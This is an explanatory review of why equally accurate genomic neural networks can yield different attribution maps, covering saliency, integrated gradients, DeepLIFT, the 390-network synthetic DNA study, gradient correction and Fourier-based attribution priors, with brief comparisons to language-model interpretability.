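# Equally accurate models with different explanations: genomic networks and language models compared

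## Genomic networks, language models and how their workings are explained

Neural networks can predict, from a stretch of DNA alone, which proteins will bind to it in a cell or whether proteins can reach it at all. Biologists then examine the trained network to find out which letters of the DNA produced the prediction. For two networks that are almost equally accurate on data kept out of training (their held-out accuracy), this analysis can still identify very different letters. Researchers who study language models, the networks behind chatbots, face a related problem. The internal parts they identify as important can change when they retrain the model, or when they repeat the analysis with a different random start or different example sentences.

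### From DNA letters to predictions

Much of the control over genes comes from stretches of DNA 100 to 1,000 letters long that contain binding sites for proteins called transcription factors (Zeitlinger, Roy and colleagues, 2025, *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics*). Each transcription factor recognises a motif, a short recurring DNA pattern that allows some variation. Motifs are usually 6 to 20 letters long, according to *Linking hierarchical classification of transcription factors*. The protein complex AP-1, for example, recognises TGASTCA, where S stands for C or G.

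A motif in the genome is not enough to show that a protein binds there, because transcription factors help or hinder one another and each type of cell has its own mix of them. Laboratories therefore measure what happens in living cells. ChIP-seq measures where a chosen protein is located on the DNA, while DNase-seq and ATAC-seq measure chromatin accessibility, meaning which stretches of DNA are open rather than packed away. A sequence-to-function network learns to predict these kinds of measurements from DNA sequence.

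The network takes numbers as input, so programmers code each position as four channels, one per letter. A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), G becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and T becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). This one-hot code turns a sequence of length L into a table of L rows and four columns. Programmers use it because numbering the letters from 1 to 4 would imply that C lies between A and G.

*Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016) describes a well-documented network of this type, trained on 2 million accessible sites from 164 cell types. Basset takes 600 letters of DNA and outputs 164 probabilities, one for each cell type, that the sequence is accessible there. Its first layer slides 300 small tables of weights, called filters, along the DNA. Training adjusts the weights until the filters respond to useful patterns, and later layers combine the responses. On held-out sequences, Basset reached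 a mean AUC of 0.895, against 0.780 for the best earlier method. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accessible site scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccessible one, so guessing gives 0.5. Newer networks are far larger. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes a million letters and predicts 5,930 sets of human measurements.

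Genomic networks appeal to biologists not only because they predict well but also because they can reveal patterns to test in the laboratory. Basset was trained without any information about motifs, yet 45% of its filters matched motifs already in a database. It also learned sequence features that a list of motifs leaves out. When Kelley and colleagues looked only at held-out sequences with the AP-1 motif near the centre, the AUC was still 0.86, although a program using only the motif would have scored 0.5. In one type of breast cell, the average predicted accessibility was 0.49 for the full motif, but it fell to 0.25 with a T just before the motif and to 0.10 with a T before and an A after.

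Reference databases have begun to include motifs extracted from networks. The *JASPAR 2026* release of a widely used motif database includes 1,259 networks trained on binding data for 240 human transcription factors, along with the motifs its curators extracted from them. The catalogue of known motifs is also incomplete. *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity* describes a search that found motifs for only 177 of 332 poorly understood factors. So when a network highlights an unfamiliar pattern, it could be the binding site of a protein that nobody has characterised yet, or an accident of that one network.

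### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each position of an input by how much that position contributed to the model's prediction or could change it. Four approaches are common in genomics.

Saliency maps consist of gradients, each of which measures how fast the output changes as one input number changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed them for photographs in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. For DNA, a saliency map has four numbers per position, and one backward pass through the network computes them all.

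Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accumulate the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input x′ to the real input x:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the network's output, and the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole change that needs explaining.

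*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a reference but passes finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients. DeepSHAP repeats this against many references and averages the results. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) connects this procedure to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

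In silico mutagenesis replaces each letter in turn with each of the three alternatives and records how much the prediction changes. It uses no gradients, but it is slow because a 600-letter sequence needs 1,800 extra predictions.

Whichever method they choose, biologists then usually look for patterns that recur across many maps. The program TF-MoDISco clusters high-scoring snippets from many sequences into candidate motifs.

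Gradients can be unreliable on DNA because of how sequences are encoded. The network is trained only on rows like (0, 1, 0, 0), whose entries sum to 1, but a gradient measures the effect of raising one entry by itself, which cannot happen in real DNA. The training data do not constrain the network's behaviour on such inputs, and held-out data cannot reveal it. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, found that at about 5 to 15% of positions the gradient pointed more than 60 degrees away from the plane on which valid inputs lie. They correct for this by subtracting the mean of the four gradient values at each position, which removes only this kind of noise. In silico mutagenesis does not need the correction because every sequence it tests is valid DNA.

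### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

A language model is a network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers can also compute attribution maps for text, but much of the work on language models concerns what happens between the input and the output.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. They commonly test the claim by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model can still do the task. This tests faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes.

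A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, as a combination of features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction in activation space and a strength that depends on the input. An activation vector is roughly the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength. For any given input, nearly all the strengths are zero.

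Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) review SAEs on genomic networks in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* and warn that a single feature often captures a fragment of a concept or merges several concepts. They recommend altering the input sequence and observing how the feature responds, rather than relying on its overlap with known motifs.

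### Two motifs that always occur together

A small invented example shows how equal accuracy and unequal explanations can go together. Suppose that every sequence in the training data and the held-out data contains both motif A and motif B, or neither. Let a be 1 if A is present and 0 if not, and define b in the same way for B. The correct output is 1 for sequences with both motifs and 0 for sequences with neither. Three models fit perfectly:

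| Model | Output, both motifs | Output, neither | Attribution to (A, B) | Output, A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: a | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Model 2: b | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Model 3: (a + b)/2 | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

More data of the same kind would not help to choose between the models. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Only a sequence that contains one motif without the other can distinguish the models, and neither data set has one. A biologist would have to synthesise such a sequence and measure it.

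Each model is a plain weighted sum, so gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and deletion of a motif all give the scores in the table. The maps differ because the models differ, and each map correctly describes its own model. However, none of the maps can show whether the cell relies on A, on B or on both. Real data are rarely this simple, but transcription factors do work together, so their motifs can also occur together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, list the redistribution of scores between correlated motifs among the known hazards of attribution.

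The methods disagree on a fourth model, which adds a and b and caps the total at 1. It too fits all the data. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this kind to show what happens when an output saturates. With both motifs present, deleting either one changes nothing and the gradient is zero, so deletion and saliency both give (0, 0), as if neither motif mattered. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, starting from a reference with neither motif, give (0.5, 0.5). Model 3 has the same map, although it outputs 0.5 for a sequence with A alone and the capped model outputs 1. Matching maps are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that two models work the same way.

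Sundararajan and colleagues propose that two networks with equal outputs on every possible input should receive identical attributions, whatever their weights. This rule does not cover Models 1, 2 and 3, which agree only on the inputs in the data. Integrated gradients and plain gradients both satisfy the rule, but DeepLIFT does not, so its maps may differ even between networks that compute the same function. Plain gradients could still differ between two networks that agree on every possible DNA sequence, because the gradient also depends on the network's outputs for inputs that are not DNA.

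### Four things that can be redrawn

Consistency here means that explanations agree when an experimenter changes something that should not matter. This could be the model, the attribution method, the data sample used to produce the explanation, or the random seed of the interpretation tool.

Researchers redraw the model by training it again from another seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and sometimes the order of the data. Each complete training from one seed is a training run. A new run may settle on B where the old one settled on A. It may also fit the noise in the training data differently without losing accuracy on held-out data. Nagai and colleagues give this effect, called benign overfitting, as one reason gradient-based maps can be unstable in accurate models.

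Changing the attribution method, or even just its baseline, can change the explanation without changing the model. In an example from outside genomics, Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of death within fifteen years. With a baseline drawn from the general population, age and sex dominated the explanation. When they compared him with other older men instead, sex dropped out, age became less important and physical activity became much more important. Both explanations are correct, because they explain the same prediction relative to different groups. DNA has no obvious neutral baseline either, so researchers have to choose one. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results both with average letter frequencies and with shuffled copies of the sequence.

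An explanation that summarises many inputs depends on which inputs were sampled. The list of motifs from TF-MoDISco depends on the sequences analysed. Similarly, researchers find a circuit by running a language model on a set of example prompts, and another set drawn from the same source may produce a circuit with different connections.

Some interpretation tools also introduce randomness. An SAE starts from random weights, as the model did, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. When an attribution method uses random shuffles of a sequence as references, a new set of shuffles will change the scores somewhat.

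The cases in the following sections differ in which of these four the experimenters varied. When they kept the model fixed, its mechanism stayed the same even if the explanation changed. When they retrained it, the mechanism may have changed, or the explanation method may have magnified a difference that hardly affects any prediction. Distinguishing these possibilities takes a further experiment.

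## Hundreds of DNA classifiers with equal accuracy and unequal attribution maps

In real DNA, nobody knows for certain which letters an attribution map should highlight, so a bad map is hard to recognise. Synthetic DNA avoids this problem because whoever generates the sequences decides where the motifs go. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues used synthetic DNA in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (2022) to compare the maps of several hundred networks that had all learned the same task almost equally well.

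### 390 networks, one task

The researchers generated 20,000 sequences of 200 letters, random except for planted known motifs. Positive sequences contained at least three "core" motifs, drawn with repeats allowed from those of five transcription factors (CTCF, SP1, YY1, GABPA and SRF). Negative sequences had motifs drawn from a pool that included 50 others. The researchers trained the networks to distinguish the two classes using 14,000 sequences, chose which stage of training to keep using another 2,000, and ran the final test on the remaining 4,000.

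Every network had four convolutional layers, which slide filters along their input as Basset's do, and one layer that combined the results. The networks differed in three ways. First, they had different activations in the first layer, meaning the function applied to each filter's response. Some used a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and others used an exponential, which turns a response z into e^z. Second, only some networks had batch normalisation, which rescales the responses in each layer to a common mean and spread during training. Third, the researchers used either standard training or one of six variants meant to make a network smoother or less sensitive to small disturbances. They report 26 combinations and 390 networks, which works out at 15 random seeds per combination.

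They then discarded every network with an AUROC below 0.97. AUROC is another name for the AUC reported for Basset. They report that 327 networks passed, but the group sizes in their table add up to 317.

For each remaining network they computed saliency maps of the positive sequences and from these an attribution signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average attribution at planted motif positions}}{\text{average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere}}$$

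A ratio of 1 means that a typical motif letter is as tall in the map as the ten worst false alarms. At 0.5, the false alarms are twice as tall. The measure is strict because it compares an average with extremes, but biologists read these maps by looking for tall letters, and a few in the wrong place are enough to mislead them.

Accuracy barely predicted this ratio. Across the 26 groups, the average AUROC ranged only from 0.973 to 0.983, while the average ratio ranged from 0.47 to 2.98. The correlation between these averages was about 0.24. Two groups with standard training had the same AUROC of 0.974, but the ratio was 0.783 for networks with a ReLU and no batch normalisation and 2.445, about three times as high, for networks with an exponential activation and batch normalisation. The researchers expected similar conclusions from integrated gradients, and from SmoothGrad, which averages the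 saliency maps of many slightly noisy copies of a sequence.

The cut-off at 0.97 leaves such a narrow band of accuracy that even a real link between accuracy and map quality would be hard to see. A network that barely beats guessing presumably has poor maps too. But the experiment does establish that accuracy does not help in choosing among networks that are all good, and those are the networks biologists interpret. Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, had already found on synthetic DNA that better generalisation does not imply better saliency maps. They also saw no clear trade-off between the two, so a biologist need not give up accuracy to get a cleaner map.

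### What improved the maps

Each cell below gives a group's average signal-to-noise ratio, followed in brackets by the number of networks that passed the accuracy filter.

| Training | ReLU, no batch norm. | Exponential, no batch norm. | ReLU, batch norm. | Exponential, batch norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.783 (12) | 1.721 (15) | 1.481 (4) | 2.445 (9) |
| Input noise | 0.943 (14) | 2.490 (13) | 0.884 (15) | 2.979 (15) |
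| Hidden-layer noise | 0.834 (12) | 2.001 (15) | 1.097 (5) | 2.785 (12) |
| Mixup | 0.749 (15) | 1.932 (15) | 1.568 (3) | 2.458 (12) |
| Manifold mixup | 0.595 (14) | 1.511 (15) | 0.555 (12) | 2.057 (14) |
| Spectral norm | 1.570 (15) | 1.782 (13) | 1.358 (8) | 2.039 (11) |
| Adversarial | 0.471 (14) | 1.148 (15) | – | – |

The activation function mattered most. The exponential group had the higher ratio in all 13 pairs of groups that differed only in their first-layer activation. Batch normalisation helped the exponential networks in all six comparisons, but its effect on the ReLU networks was mixed.

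Koo and Ploenzke (2021) proposed using an exponential in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*. They reasoned that an exponential magnifies whatever passes through it, turning a response of 1 into 2.7 and a response of 5 into 148. If a filter responds to random background DNA, the later layers receive a huge amount of noise that they can't easily cancel. To succeed, the network has to learn first-layer filters that respond to a motif and not to other DNA. With a ReLU, the first layer can pick up fragments of motifs along with some noise, and deeper layers can assemble the fragments and compensate for the noise. The prediction is still right, but the attribution map is harder to read. The effect also appeared beyond synthetic DNA. When Koo and Ploenzke trained two versions of Basset, the areas under their precision-recall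 curves (another accuracy measure) were 0.486 with a ReLU and 0.489 with an exponential, but the share of first-layer filters that matched a known motif was 37% with the ReLU and 62% with the exponential.

Koo, Qian and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics* that networks are easier to interpret if small changes to the input have little effect on their predictions. The table of six training variants shows that the different ways of pursuing this robustness are far from interchangeable.

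Input noise (random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.15, added to the one-hot code of each training sequence) raised the ratio in three of the four settings. Adding noise to a randomly chosen layer, which could be a hidden layer, also raised the ratio in three of the four, but by less.

Mixup blends two training sequences, for example 70% of one and 30% of the other, and trains the network to predict the same blend of their labels. It made little difference in any setting, and the largest gain was from 1.721 to 1.932. Manifold mixup, which can also blend the activations inside the network, lowered the ratio in all four settings. This fits with Labelson and colleagues' finding that more conventional regularisation, when carefully tuned, could match manifold mixup in both accuracy and map quality.

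Spectral-norm regularisation penalises the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. Without batch normalisation, it doubled the ratio for ReLU networks, from 0.783 to 1.570, and hardly changed it for exponential networks. It lowered the ratio in the other two settings.

Adversarial training is the most direct attempt at robustness. For each training sequence, the researchers searched for the disturbance that would hurt the prediction most, changing no input number by more than 0.05, and then trained the network on the disturbed version. From the twenty-first pass through the data onward, they trained it only on disturbed sequences. The ratio fell from 0.783 to 0.471 with a ReLU and from 1.721 to 1.148 with an exponential, the only two settings reported. The disturbed sequences are impossible as DNA, since no real letter has the code 0.95, but that probably doesn't explain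 the drop, because input noise also produces impossible DNA and mostly helped.

Adversarial training can work on other kinds of data. *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* describes a test of how well six interpretation methods found 65 key genes, known in advance, in simulated measurements of gene activity. Gene activity varies continuously, so a slightly disturbed measurement is still plausible. This may be why the results differ from those for DNA classifiers, though nobody has run the comparison that would settle the question.

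All of these effects are somewhat uncertain, because the table gives averages without any measure of spread and the filter removed very different numbers of networks from each group. It removed the most from the ReLU networks with batch normalisation, where only four networks with standard training and three with mixup passed, compared with all 15 with input noise. This was the only setting in which input noise appeared to hurt, with a ratio of 0.884 against 1.481, and that comparison is between 15 networks with input noise and four with standard training.

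The networks differ in architecture and training procedure as well as seed, which is a larger limitation for the question of retraining. Changing the design can shift map quality by a factor of three. Because the table averages over seeds within each group, it doesn't show how much two networks of the same design would differ.

### Scoring maps without knowing the answer

The signal-to-noise ratio can only be calculated for synthetic DNA. For real data, Majdandzic and colleagues proposed two measures that need no knowledge of the true motifs. Both measure how consistent a single network's maps are across sequences. They assume that a real motif occurs in many sequences and should look similar in all their maps, whereas noise should look different each time.

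The k-mer measure looks at which short words the maps highlight. A k-mer is a word of k letters, and here k is 6:

1. For each sequence, keep the positions whose attributions are in that sequence's top tenth.
2. Extend each unbroken run of such positions by two letters at one end, since noisy maps often miss part of a motif.
3. Count the six-letter words in the runs that are long enough to contain one, and convert the counts into frequencies P(w).
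4. Do the same for the complete test sequences to get the background frequencies Q(w).
5. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The sum runs over all 4,096 possible words. If the maps highlight positions at random, P resembles Q and D is close to zero. If they keep highlighting the same motifs, a few words become much more frequent than in the background and D rises.

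The other measure, k-attr-mean, uses the attribution values themselves, four at each position, one per DNA letter. The researchers subtract the mean of the four values, then average each letter's values over three neighbouring positions. The four values at each position then sum to zero, so only three are independent, and the position can be treated as a point in three-dimensional space, with a direction and a distance from the centre. The researchers again keep only the top tenth of positions in each sequence, then divide the directions into small cells, like a grid of latitude and longitude. They add up the points in each cell, giving each point a weight that depends on its distance from the centre.

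A position in a motif tends to produce the same pattern of four values wherever the motif occurs, so its points cluster in the same direction, while noise scatters them. To measure the clustering, the researchers blurred the grid until the small clusters disappeared, then computed the divergence between the original and blurred grids. When they looked up the sequences behind a given cluster, the sequences were often identical and part of a known motif.

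On the synthetic data, k-attr-mean followed the true signal-to-noise ratio better than the k-mer measure did, with a correlation of about 0.83 across the 26 group averages, against 0.38. Much of that correlation comes from the difference between exponential and ReLU networks, since every exponential group had a higher k-attr-mean score than every ReLU group. The correlation falls to about 0.64 among the exponential groups alone and to about 0.1 among the ReLU groups. So k-attr-mean distinguishes well between networks with an exponential first layer, which did go with better maps, and ReLU networks, but these averages give little reason to trust it for ranking ReLU networks. The k-mer measure gave the two adversarial groups by far the lowest scores in the table.

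The researchers then applied both measures to 26 existing networks that predict chromatin accessibility in 15 human cell lines from 2,048 letters of real DNA. They computed 3,968 saliency maps for one of the cell lines. The networks whose predictions best matched the measurements did not have the most consistent maps. Three networks had nearly equal correlations between prediction and measurement (0.605, 0.606 and 0.607), but their k-attr-mean scores were 0.494, 0.289 and 0.174.

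Without planted motifs, there was no ratio to check these scores against, so the researchers compared example maps by eye. They judged that the networks with higher scores showed known motifs more clearly. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract details from 3,575 papers that applied interpretation methods in genomics. They found that nearly half also relied on visual inspection to validate the results, while fewer than 3% did laboratory experiments.

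The two measures can also rank the same network very differently. Among the 26 accessibility networks, a version of Basset with an exponential activation has the second-highest k-attr-mean score and the lowest k-mer score. Someone who used only one measure would either choose that network or reject it, depending on the measure, and real data have no ground truth for checking which decision is right.

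A network can also score highly when it has learned very little. Suppose that each of the five core motifs was a single six-letter word and that all 4,096 words were equally common in the background. A network that highlighted all five motifs equally often would score log(4,096/5), or about 6.7 with natural logarithms. A network that had found only one would score higher, at log(4,096) or about 8.3, even though it would be less useful to a biologist. Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a measure of how diverse the recurring patterns are. They also expect their measures to be less sensitive when a network predicts many things at once, because the patterns crowd together.

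For the same reason, consistency within one network does not imply agreement between networks. In the invented example with motifs A and B, Models 1 and 2 would each have perfectly consistent maps, but Model 1's maps would have nothing in common with Model 2's.

A consistent pattern is also not necessarily a binding site. Zhou and colleagues tested five interpretation methods on networks that predict where transcription factors bind, including SP1, which binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP, which binds in regions rich in A and T. On one network, the stretch of DNA with the highest attribution almost never overlapped the known binding site of either factor, whichever method they used. They suspect that the overall letter composition distorted the explanations. If a network relied on composition, its attribution maps would repeatedly highlight k-mers rich in G and C, and so would score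 well on the k-mer measure.

### Two kinds of noise that test accuracy misses

In 2022, Majdandzic and colleagues pointed to benign overfitting as a reason an accurate network can have a bad attribution map. A flexible network can memorise wrongly labelled training sequences by bending its function sharply around them. Held-out sequences rarely land close enough to these bends to be affected, so accuracy stays high, but attribution methods measure how the function behaves in the immediate neighbourhood of a sequence.

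A function of one variable shows how far apart the two can drift. Take any smooth function f and add a small, fast wiggle:

$$g(x) = f(x) + 0.001\,\sin(1000x)$$

The two functions never differ by more than 0.001, so no accuracy test of ordinary size could separate them. Their slopes, though, differ by as much as 1, because the slope of the wiggle is cos(1000x). If the slope of f is about 0.2, the slope of g says almost nothing about it. (One remedy, a Fourier penalty, discourages rapid variation of this kind in the attribution map during training.)

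In silico mutagenesis does not fully avoid this problem either. It relies on the network's predictions for all 600 single-letter variants of a 200-letter sequence. A held-out set of 4,000 independently generated sequences will almost never include one of these variants, so a network could be wrong about many single-letter changes without losing test accuracy.

*Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (2024) shows when overfitting is harmless in a simple case, a single attention head (a basic component of language models) that has fitted its training data perfectly. The head still predicts well on new data if the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise, but overfitting harms its accuracy if the signal is weaker. The required strength shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves it. The theory covers only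 predictions, and a head that predicts well could still have an erratic gradient.

Benign overfitting remains a proposed explanation for the maps in the 2022 experiment. The researchers did not measure how much noise each network had memorised, and several training variants that should have discouraged memorising made the maps worse.

For gradients that leave the space of real DNA, the argument is exact. Let f be a trained network, and write A, C, G and T for the four input numbers at one position. Now define a second network that differs from f by a single term, with any constant c:

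$$g = f + c\,(A + C + G + T - 1)$$

In real DNA exactly one of the four numbers is 1 and the others are 0, so the bracket is zero. The networks f and g therefore make identical predictions for every DNA sequence that exists or could exist. But the derivative of the extra term with respect to each of the four numbers is c, so all four gradients at that position change by c. Here is an example with c = 2 at a position where the sequence has an A:

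| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of f | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Gradient of g | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Gradient of g minus its mean | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A saliency map usually displays only the value for the letter that is present. The A would be 0.5 units tall in the map of f and 2.5 in the map of g, and a biologist might well conclude from g's map that this position is important. The mean of g's four gradients is 2, and subtracting it from each of them gives f's gradients.

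In this example, the four gradients of f average zero. If they did not, the correction would remove their mean too, and the corrected maps of f and g would still agree. The constant c can also vary from one sequence to another. If c is a function of the whole input, the bracket multiplies its derivatives. The bracket is zero for real DNA, so those terms vanish and the four gradients still shift by the same amount.

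Valid inputs at a position lie on the plane where the four numbers add up to 1, and the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) is perpendicular to that plane. The correction subtracts the mean, which removes exactly the part of the gradient that points in this direction. In the example, the gradient of g points about 82 degrees away from the plane.

In their 2023 paper on this correction, Majdandzic and colleagues measured how common such angles are. The gradient was more than 30 degrees away from the plane at 20 to 40% of positions, and the figures were similar for networks trained on real binding data. They also trained four network designs on synthetic DNA, 50 times each from different random starting weights, and compared the maps with the planted motifs before and after the correction. The correction consistently made the maps more accurate, whether they came from saliency, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad.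 At positions where the gradient pointed far from the plane, the correction improved scores inside motifs and reduced false scores in the background.

Larger random starting weights made the gradients stray much further from the plane. That makes sense if training mostly leaves the network's behaviour off the plane unchanged. Real DNA provides no training signal to change it, so some of the initial randomness can persist to the end. Two training runs could then have different saliency maps purely because of randomness left over from their seeds, even if the networks treat real DNA the same way.

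Majdandzic and colleagues suggest that mixup and similar methods might control this behaviour during training. There is reason to doubt this for mixup on the input. A blend of 70% A and 30% C has the code (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), which still adds up to 1. Every blended sequence therefore stays in the same plane as the real letters, and the extra term in g would remain zero. Random noise does leave the plane, so a large c would increase the training loss of a network trained with it. In the 2022 experiment, input noise gave a higher signal-to-noise ratio than mixup in three of the four settings, although that comparison has all the weaknesses already described.

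The correction takes one line of code, and its inventors rarely saw it make a map look worse, so they recommend applying it to every gradient-based map. It often changes little, because many of the largest angles occur at positions with low scores. It also cannot remove noise within the plane. If a network has fitted the noise in its training data and its output changes strangely when a real A becomes a real C, the corrected map will still show that change, and will accurately reflect the network's behavior.

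### The view in 2026

In 2026, Nagai and colleagues from the same laboratory still listed both problems. They describe the gradient correction as a way to reduce the noise without eliminating it. They say the same of gauge fixing, a more general technique that picks one standard set of numbers from the many that describe the same function.

They also treat the situation in the 2022 experiment as normal, writing that broad searches over architectures and training settings routinely produce several networks with similar accuracy. They agree with Koo and Ploenzke that first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs unless the design encourages it, for example through a strongly nonlinear activation. Many newer networks predict a profile of values along the DNA instead of one number. Attribution methods usually need a single number to explain, so the researcher has to choose how to condense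 the profile, and that choice can change the attribution map considerably.

Their main advice is to use attribution maps to form hypotheses and then test these with virtual experiments. For instance, to find out whether a network relies on a motif, researchers can insert it into many random sequences and average the change in the prediction. Averaging reduces the influence of the other contents of any one sequence. The experiment also measures the effect of the motif as a whole, which a map of single letters cannot do.

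These experiments also have a weakness, because they run the network on sequences unlike its training data. If its predictions for these sequences are wrong, even a flawless interpretation method will give a misleading picture of the biology. Nagai and colleagues therefore want laboratories to measure the effects of deliberate changes to DNA, especially where the networks fail, and to train the networks further on the results.

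## Transcription-factor models retrained from thirty random starts

In *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) used real measurements and kept the network design fixed while varying the random start, unlike the researchers who compared 390 networks of varied design. Networks that differed only in their starting weights highlighted different letters in the same sequence, and some missed motifs that others found. Tseng and colleagues then added a training penalty that favours motif-like attribution maps, and measured whether separate runs agreed more.

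The problem extends beyond DNA. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) describes networks that classify samples using several kinds of molecular measurements at once. A molecule that ranked among the most important in one run sometimes ranked below the median after training from another random start.

### Four datasets and two kinds of network

Three of the four datasets came from ChIP-seq. One covered the transcription factor SPI1 in four cell types, another covered GATA2 in three, and the third covered Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 in mouse embryonic stem cells. The fourth dataset was DNase-seq data on chromatin accessibility in K562, a leukaemia cell line.

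Tseng and colleagues trained two kinds of network on each dataset. A binary network takes 1,000 letters of DNA and predicts whether a peak, a region of significantly raised signal, overlaps the centre. A profile network takes 1,346 letters and predicts the signal at every position. The shape of the signal helps a profile network locate the motifs, whereas a binary network learns only from yes-or-no labels and overfits more easily.

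The researchers trained the binary networks from 30 random starts without the penalty and another 30 with it. They computed the maps with DeepSHAP, using shuffled copies of each sequence as references. The shuffling preserved the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs.

### A penalty on high frequencies

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) call a training penalty on a model's attributions an attribution prior. Tseng and colleagues designed one based on the length of motifs. A motif covers at least six or seven letters, so attribution that jumps up and down from one letter to the next is probably noise.

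A Fourier transform makes this idea precise by writing a list of numbers as a sum of waves. In a map of 1,000 positions, wave i completes i cycles along the sequence, so each cycle is 1000/i letters long. The fastest wave, number 500, changes direction at every letter. A smooth bump as wide as a motif consists almost entirely of slow waves, while a single tall letter on a flat background contains all 500 waves in equal amounts.

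For each positive training sequence, the computation runs as follows:

1. Compute the attribution at each position from the network's gradients, and smooth the result slightly.
2. Take the Fourier transform and keep the magnitude m_i of each wave.
3. Divide each magnitude by their total, which gives shares m̂_i that add up to 1.
4. Add up the shares, with less weight for the fast waves, and subtract the sum from 1:

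$$L_p = 1 - \sum_i w_i\,\hat m_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i \le T \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{1+(i-T)^s} & i > T \end{cases}$$

The researchers set the cut-off, T, from the length of the shortest plausible motif. For a seven-letter motif in a sequence of 1,000 letters, T is near wave 143. The parameter s controls how quickly the weights fall beyond T. With s set to 0.2, the value used throughout, the weight drops to 0.5 at the first wave after T, then declines slowly to about 0.28 a hundred waves later and 0.24 at wave 500.

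The total training loss is

$$L = L_c + \lambda L_p$$

where L_c is the ordinary loss for wrong predictions and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The researchers used λ = 1 for binary networks. For profile networks they set λ to half the ordinary loss of a network trained without the penalty. In both cases the aim was to keep the two terms on a similar scale.

Ignoring the smoothing in step 1, a map with only one tall letter has a penalty of about 0.52. A smooth bump seven letters wide at half its height has a penalty below 0.01. Moving the bump along the sequence barely changes the magnitudes, so the network can find motifs anywhere. Shrinking the whole map doesn't lower the penalty, because step 3 removes the overall size.

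These frequencies describe variation along the DNA sequence. The fast wiggle in the earlier example, 0.001 sin(1000x), was in a network's output as its input changed, so the penalty can discourage such wiggles only indirectly, when they make the values of neighbouring letters in a map uneven.

### TF-MoDISco and its measure of similarity

Tseng and colleagues compared maps from different runs using a measure from the motif-finding program TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*. The program adds up the attributions in a sliding window and keeps the windows whose totals stand out from the noise. It compares these windows quickly by the short sequences they contain, then compares each one more carefully with its nearest neighbours, 500 of them by default. Finally, it clusters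 the windows, aligns the members of each cluster and averages them into a motif.

The careful comparison uses continuous Jaccard similarity. Ordinary Jaccard similarity divides the overlap of two sets by their union. For two lists of numbers u and v, the continuous version takes the smaller absolute value at each position as the overlap, with a minus sign if the two numbers have opposite signs, and the larger absolute value as the union:

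$$J(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(u_i)\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\min(|u_i|,|v_i|)}{\sum_i \max(|u_i|,|v_i|)}$$

An example from the technical note shows why the developers of continuous Jaccard similarity preferred it to correlation. The list (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) matches (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) at one position and (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1) at six. Correlation is higher for the single match (0.98 versus 0.87) because multiplying values together gives large ones extra influence. Continuous Jaccard similarity is higher for the six matches (7/11 versus 4/11).

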